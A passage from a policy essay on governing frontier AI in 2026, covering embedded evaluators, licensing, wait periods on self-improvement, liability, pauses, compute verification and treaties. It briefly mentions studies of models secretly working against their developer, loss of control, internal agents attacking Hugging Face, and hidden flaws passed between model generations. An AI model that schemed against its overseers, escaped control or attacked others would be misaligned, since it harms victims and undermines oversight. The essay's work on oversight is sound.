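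Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking regulation, thinks the comparison fails because supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or close it. The evaluators could only investigate and report, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. Hill says the evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if the company also chose them and controlled what they saw.

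Evaluators without a veto can still be useful. In the two-company example, they could confirm to each company that the other had stopped. They can also make it harder for executives to claim they did not know about a danger. But they could not stop a company that was determined to continue.

OpenAI's first arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that each gets access only to what its assessment needs. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against the company.

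OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal. This is better than silence, but an employee's warning about a danger that left no records might never become public.

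More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the conditions for credible inspections. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

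Independent inspectors would still need to know what to measure. Cotra warns that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that an auditor could clearly disprove. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's reserves with a legal minimum, but an AI evaluator may find serious problems without being able to show that the company violated an agreed standard.

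### Powers to block or delay a model

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the US government some of the power that inspectors lack. The proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine every AI model above a compute threshold for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

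Power over releases would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. In November, Amodei added a "speed limit" on self-improvement to his proposals for legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the technology writer Michael Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

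A compulsory wait would set a minimum time between generations of AI, however quickly the models worked. If each generation had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a company could complete at most four generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. Officials could also check a date much more easily than measure a doubling of progress.

But the older model could continue the research during the wait, and the company could make each generation a bigger improvement over the last. It might also improve a model through many small updates and claim that none of them produced a new one. The wait is also too short for the kind of review that companies now get. METR's review of Anthropic's July models took 16 weeks to appear, which is longer than even the proposed legal wait.

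The US Congress has not passed anything like this. OpenAI supports the part of the proposed bipartisan FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants governments and auditors to enforce the companies' safety policies. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks legislation may become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the president may resist it.

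### Regulating uses instead

Critics of capability limits would rather regulate what people do with AI, because people can observe harms but can only estimate what a model might do. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can show what it lost, and courts have long experience of deciding whether carelessness caused a loss. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it, and it knows more about its own systems than any official does. Amodei concedes the general point that regulators often lack the information to weigh costs and benefits well.

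Limits on capability can also burden harmless work. A rule that delayed every large model would delay those intended for medical research, while a rule on uses could allow the research and control the sale of the resulting drugs.

Compliance costs may also protect the largest companies from competition. A $20 million audit would take 4% of a company's annual revenue if it earned $500 million, but only 0.04% if it earned $50 billion. When Amodei made his proposals in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Exempting smaller developers, as New York does, reduces this problem, but the exemption is only safe while dangerous systems are too expensive for small companies to build.

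Premise 5 is the main reply to the case for regulating uses. A rule on how hospitals or banks use AI doesn't apply to a model that works only on its successor. Liability covers more, because a developer can be liable when its internal agents attack somebody else. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, and officials could investigate it. But a hidden flaw passed from one model to the next has no victim until it causes harm, when it may be too late for a court to help.

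Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $200 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If humanity went extinct, no court would be left to award damages. Liability is therefore a good way to deal with incidents like those in 2026, but a poor substitute for prevention if premises 3 and 4 are true.

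Governments can both inspect AI companies and hold them liable for harm, but the Future of Life Institute fears that they will give up liability to get inspections. Its policy director, Brakel, called the proposals for on-site inspectors "excellent first steps", but said that governments "absolutely must not" build a liability shield for AI companies. Under such a shield, people harmed by a company's AI might be unable to sue because the company had passed an inspection. The company would then have less reason to look for dangers that the inspectors had missed.

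Some protection from lawsuits might encourage companies to be more open with inspectors, since they would be less afraid of handing evidence to people who might sue them. A law could achieve much of this by letting a company cite a good inspection as evidence that it had been careful, while leaving the court free to decide that it had not been careful enough.

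## Enforcement between countries

An American or European regulator can punish a company that sells AI in its market, but it has little power over a laboratory in a country whose government wants the work to continue. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote in a September 2026 letter that "No country can govern this technology alone". According to Global Issues, he said Chinese and American companies lead the field and asked the two countries to align their rules so that neither gains by weakening them.

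### If one country stops

Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have a 10% chance of losing control of a system that could cause a worldwide catastrophe, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses control is then 19%. If the United States stopped, that chance would nearly halve, to 10%, but Americans would still be exposed to what remained. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that accidentally loses control of its AI endangers every other state.

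The 10% might also change. With nobody to catch up with, Chinese developers might be more careful, or they might hurry to use their lead. They would also have fewer American models and papers to learn from, which could slow them down. Anthropic concluded that a single laboratory could pause immediately on its own, but that this would mainly change who was in front.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards a change in which country leads in AI as a danger in itself, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those,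 he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Anyone who accepts premise 3 has reason to take this seriously, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can control.

### Starting, ending and judging a pause

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. It did not propose an answer to any of these questions.

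A rate of progress would be a poor trigger for an agreement between rival states. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, even though they were cooperating and METR had staff inside the company. States could choose a cruder trigger that everyone can see, such as a date, the size of a data centre or an incident in which an AI system does serious damage. It may apply at the wrong time, but states might never agree that a given rate of progress had been reached.

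The rule for ending a pause matters as much. If the pause lasts until everyone agrees to resume, a country that is behind can prolong it indefinitely. If it expires unless everyone agrees to renew it, the country in the lead can end it alone. One compromise would be a fixed pause of, say, two years, which a majority could extend for as long as developers can't make a strong argument that their next models are safe.

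A judge needs technical skill and enough independence for both sides to accept the verdict. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, separates fact-finding from punishment. Its inspectors report what they find, and the governments on its board decide whether to refer a violation to the UN Security Council. An AI agency built this way would have the same main weakness, because the United States and China can each veto action by the Council. But other countries could still use the agency's findings to decide when to stop complying with the agreement themselves.

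### Verification through compute

Inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips' strategic importance to that of uranium in the nuclear age.

The maker would record each chip's identity at the factory, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal, so that inspectors could compare the number made with the number in use. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, track inventories and use chips that can report their location. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner had secretly moved 1% of its chips elsewhere, a check of 300 would find at least one missing 95% of the time. If it had moved only 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

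Inspectors would then visit data centres. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity and very fast connections between chips. The table gives rough figures for a month-long training run on chips like Nvidia's H100. Each chip does about 400 trillion useful calculations a second and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Size of training run, in calculations | Chips | Electricity, in megawatts | American homes that use as much |
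|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1,200 |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 | 12,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 | 120,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 1 million | 1,400 | 1.2 million |

The largest of these runs would be hard to hide from satellites or from people who monitor the power grid, but the smallest would fit inside an ordinary building.

Finally, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the run and check that it produced the next snapshot. If the developer had secretly trained a different model, some of its chips would hold snapshots that didn't match its records. Inspectors could do this on equipment in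 the developer's building, so they would not have to take the weights away.

Rival states can't yet rely on such hardware, and the chips already in use would need new software or extra equipment. Brakel wants governments to invest more in the hardware now, so that it is ready for an agreement that includes China and the United States.

### How a country could cheat

Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A training run may last a few weeks, and the same chips can do ordinary work before and after it, whereas a silo stands in one place for years and has one purpose. If a country with a million chips hid 1% of them, it could use the hidden chips to complete a run of 10²⁵ calculations in a month.

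Better software makes training runs easier to hide every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a model of a given ability moves up one row of the table about every two years. A model that takes a million chips to train today would take about 12,000 in four years, so inspectors who would have noticed the first training run in satellite images might miss the second. States could keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better algorithms, but a small team can do some of that research with very little equipment.

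Inspectors would find it harder still to spot AI research by AI, because it doesn't look like training. An agent that designs a new algorithm produces text and code, just as an agent that writes tax software does, and it runs on the same chips. A company with a million chips serving customers could switch 50,000 of them to running AI researchers without using any more electricity. Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem, because much of it consists of running the model on practice problems.

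To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read what the models wrote, which customers would resent, or trust another program to read it and report only violations. Inspectors might do better to look for experiments. If compute is a severe bottleneck, AI systems doing research won't get far without many chips to test their ideas on. If compute isn't a severe bottleneck, limits on large training runs would miss much of the process that premise 1 describes.

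### What carries over from missile treaties

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and spent years stationed outside one missile plant in each country, checking what left it.

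The treaty was easier to verify because it banned a whole class of missile. If each side had been allowed 500, inspectors would have had to find and count them all, but under a total ban a single missile proved a violation. A ban on every training run above a certain size would have the same advantage over an agreement to "slow down". The treaty also shows how inspectors can check one fact without learning everything else. The first stage of the SS-25, a permitted Soviet missile, looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors used a scanner to tell them apart without dismantling the missile. Repeating a small part of a training run would similarly let inspectors check it without learning everything about it.

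Other features of the treaty don't apply to AI. A destroyed missile can't be recovered, but deleting a model's weights can leave a copy on another disk. Medium-range missiles had no civilian use, while hospitals and banks use the same chips as AI laboratories. The treaty also had only two parties at first, and China never joined.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. A five-year dispute about missiles was bad but survivable. A dispute that long about AI could be more dangerous, because at recent rates AI time horizons would double at least 15 times in five years. Anthropic notes that the infrastructure and trust behind such agreements took decades to build, and says "We don't have that long".

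### A conditional pause

Anthropic's strategy is a coordinated pause, in which several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would stop or slow down under the same conditions. Each could check that the others had done so, so none would have to go first and hope that the others followed. Anthropic has promised to help build the necessary systems, and expects that it would take part if they existed.

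The offer's weakness is that it requires nothing of Anthropic until everyone else accepts it, so one holdout near the frontier could keep it from ever taking effect. Amodei has also become more explicit in opposing a stop or pause in AI development, which in November he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He prefers what he calls pacing, which he explained in September would mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their faults.

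Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips. China would have to accept limits while the United States kept an advantage in compute. In a separate essay about 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's government to catch up. It will be hard to convince Chinese officials that a slowdown proposed on these terms is about safety. But the American advantage could give China a reason to bargain, since it might lose an unrestricted race.

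### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training cap, so a small unregistered cluster would pose little danger by itself. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify, but people could keep using today's models.

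This is the only main strategy that directly addresses the fear of a single large training run designed by people. It also requires the greatest sacrifices. The cap is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes that a model needs extra supervision, so it would end frontier training. Governments would have to decide which research was too dangerous to allow and monitor the people who might do it, including university scientists.

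Progress since 2025 has made the plan harder to carry out. Existing models can now do much of the work of AI research, so the chips members kept for ordinary use could also run forbidden projects. The draft acknowledges that new capabilities or methods could make the agreement less effective and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

Members would also have to deal with countries that refused to join. Yudkowsky has argued that members must be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, preventing it might justify a serious risk of war, but the case for bombing is much weaker if premise 4 is only possibly true.

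### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will threaten sabotage whether or not they sign a treaty. They argue that a state's hurried bid to dominate the world through AI would endanger everyone if the state lost control of the system, and would leave its rivals at its mercy if it kept control. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case, first with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no state would make such a bid knowing its rivals would respond this way.

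They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the AI superpowers' position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of their facilities to avoid mistakes. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists, because threats of sabotage would not deter them.

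The strategy has an advantage over the pause and the treaty because it doesn't depend on trust, but it works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI research speeds up gradually, often on chips that also serve customers. A state might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a harmless data centre if it acted on suspicion. Such a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers. If the chance of one were 2% each year, the chance of at least one within 20 years would be about 33%.

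Sabotage may also achieve less than Hendrycks and colleagues hope. Destroying a data centre delays a project, but the weights and the researchers' knowledge can survive elsewhere. If developers need fewer chips each year, attackers will have more and smaller targets to find. The threat of sabotage is probably more useful as a reason for states to negotiate an agreement, and as a penalty for breaking it, than as a substitute for an agreement.

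### Where governments stand

No group of governments has agreed to limit what AI systems can do. On 7 September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the UN Human Rights Council for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement calling for control of frontier AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

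The statement asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help to verify them and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Calling a meeting is much weaker than halting a project, but states would first have to agree on the thresholds, and that would be progress. The signatories also want companies to test models before deployment, which may be too late if premise 5 is right.

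Several world leaders think the US government is reluctant to deal with the risks, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI firms asked the UN on 23 September to regulate their technology, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

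The United States and China took a smaller step when Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text refers to "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports.

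A channel of this kind could stop an accident from turning into a conflict and would make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous, but it would not limit either country's research. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, 24 years before they signed the treaty on medium-range missiles.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. A UN scientific panel already exists to give every country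 the same evidence. Common methods would help with any of the three strategies, because states can't enforce a limit that each of them measures differently.

### Who would gain from a limit

A global limit could give great power to the people who enforced it. An agency that knew where every advanced chip was and how it was being used could spy on companies or favour some countries over others. A limit could also preserve the current ranking of countries, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Karpf objects to letting the leading company set the pace, and smaller countries could make the same objection about the leading states. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

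But an unrestricted race would also concentrate power in whichever country or company won it. A limit that applied to the leaders too would at least stop them from pulling further ahead. Inspectors who checked only the size of training runs would learn much less than a general surveillance agency. Countries could also share the benefits of the AI they still allowed. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

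Critics also fear that honest countries would stop while others cheated and took the lead. Anthropic agrees that the temptation to cheat would be enormous. But a country that cheated would have to work in secret, with far fewer chips than it could use openly. If that slowed it to a tenth of the normal pace, it would need ten months to gain a one-month lead. Hundreds of engineers would know about the project, and any of them might reveal it.

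Automation weakens both protections. If AI agents did most of the research, a secret project would need fewer people and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers. If they also made the research ten times as fast, a cheating country could gain a month's lead every month despite its shortage of chips. Inspectors would then have to find violations within weeks instead of years, so a limit would be much easier to enforce if countries agreed on it before research sped up that much.
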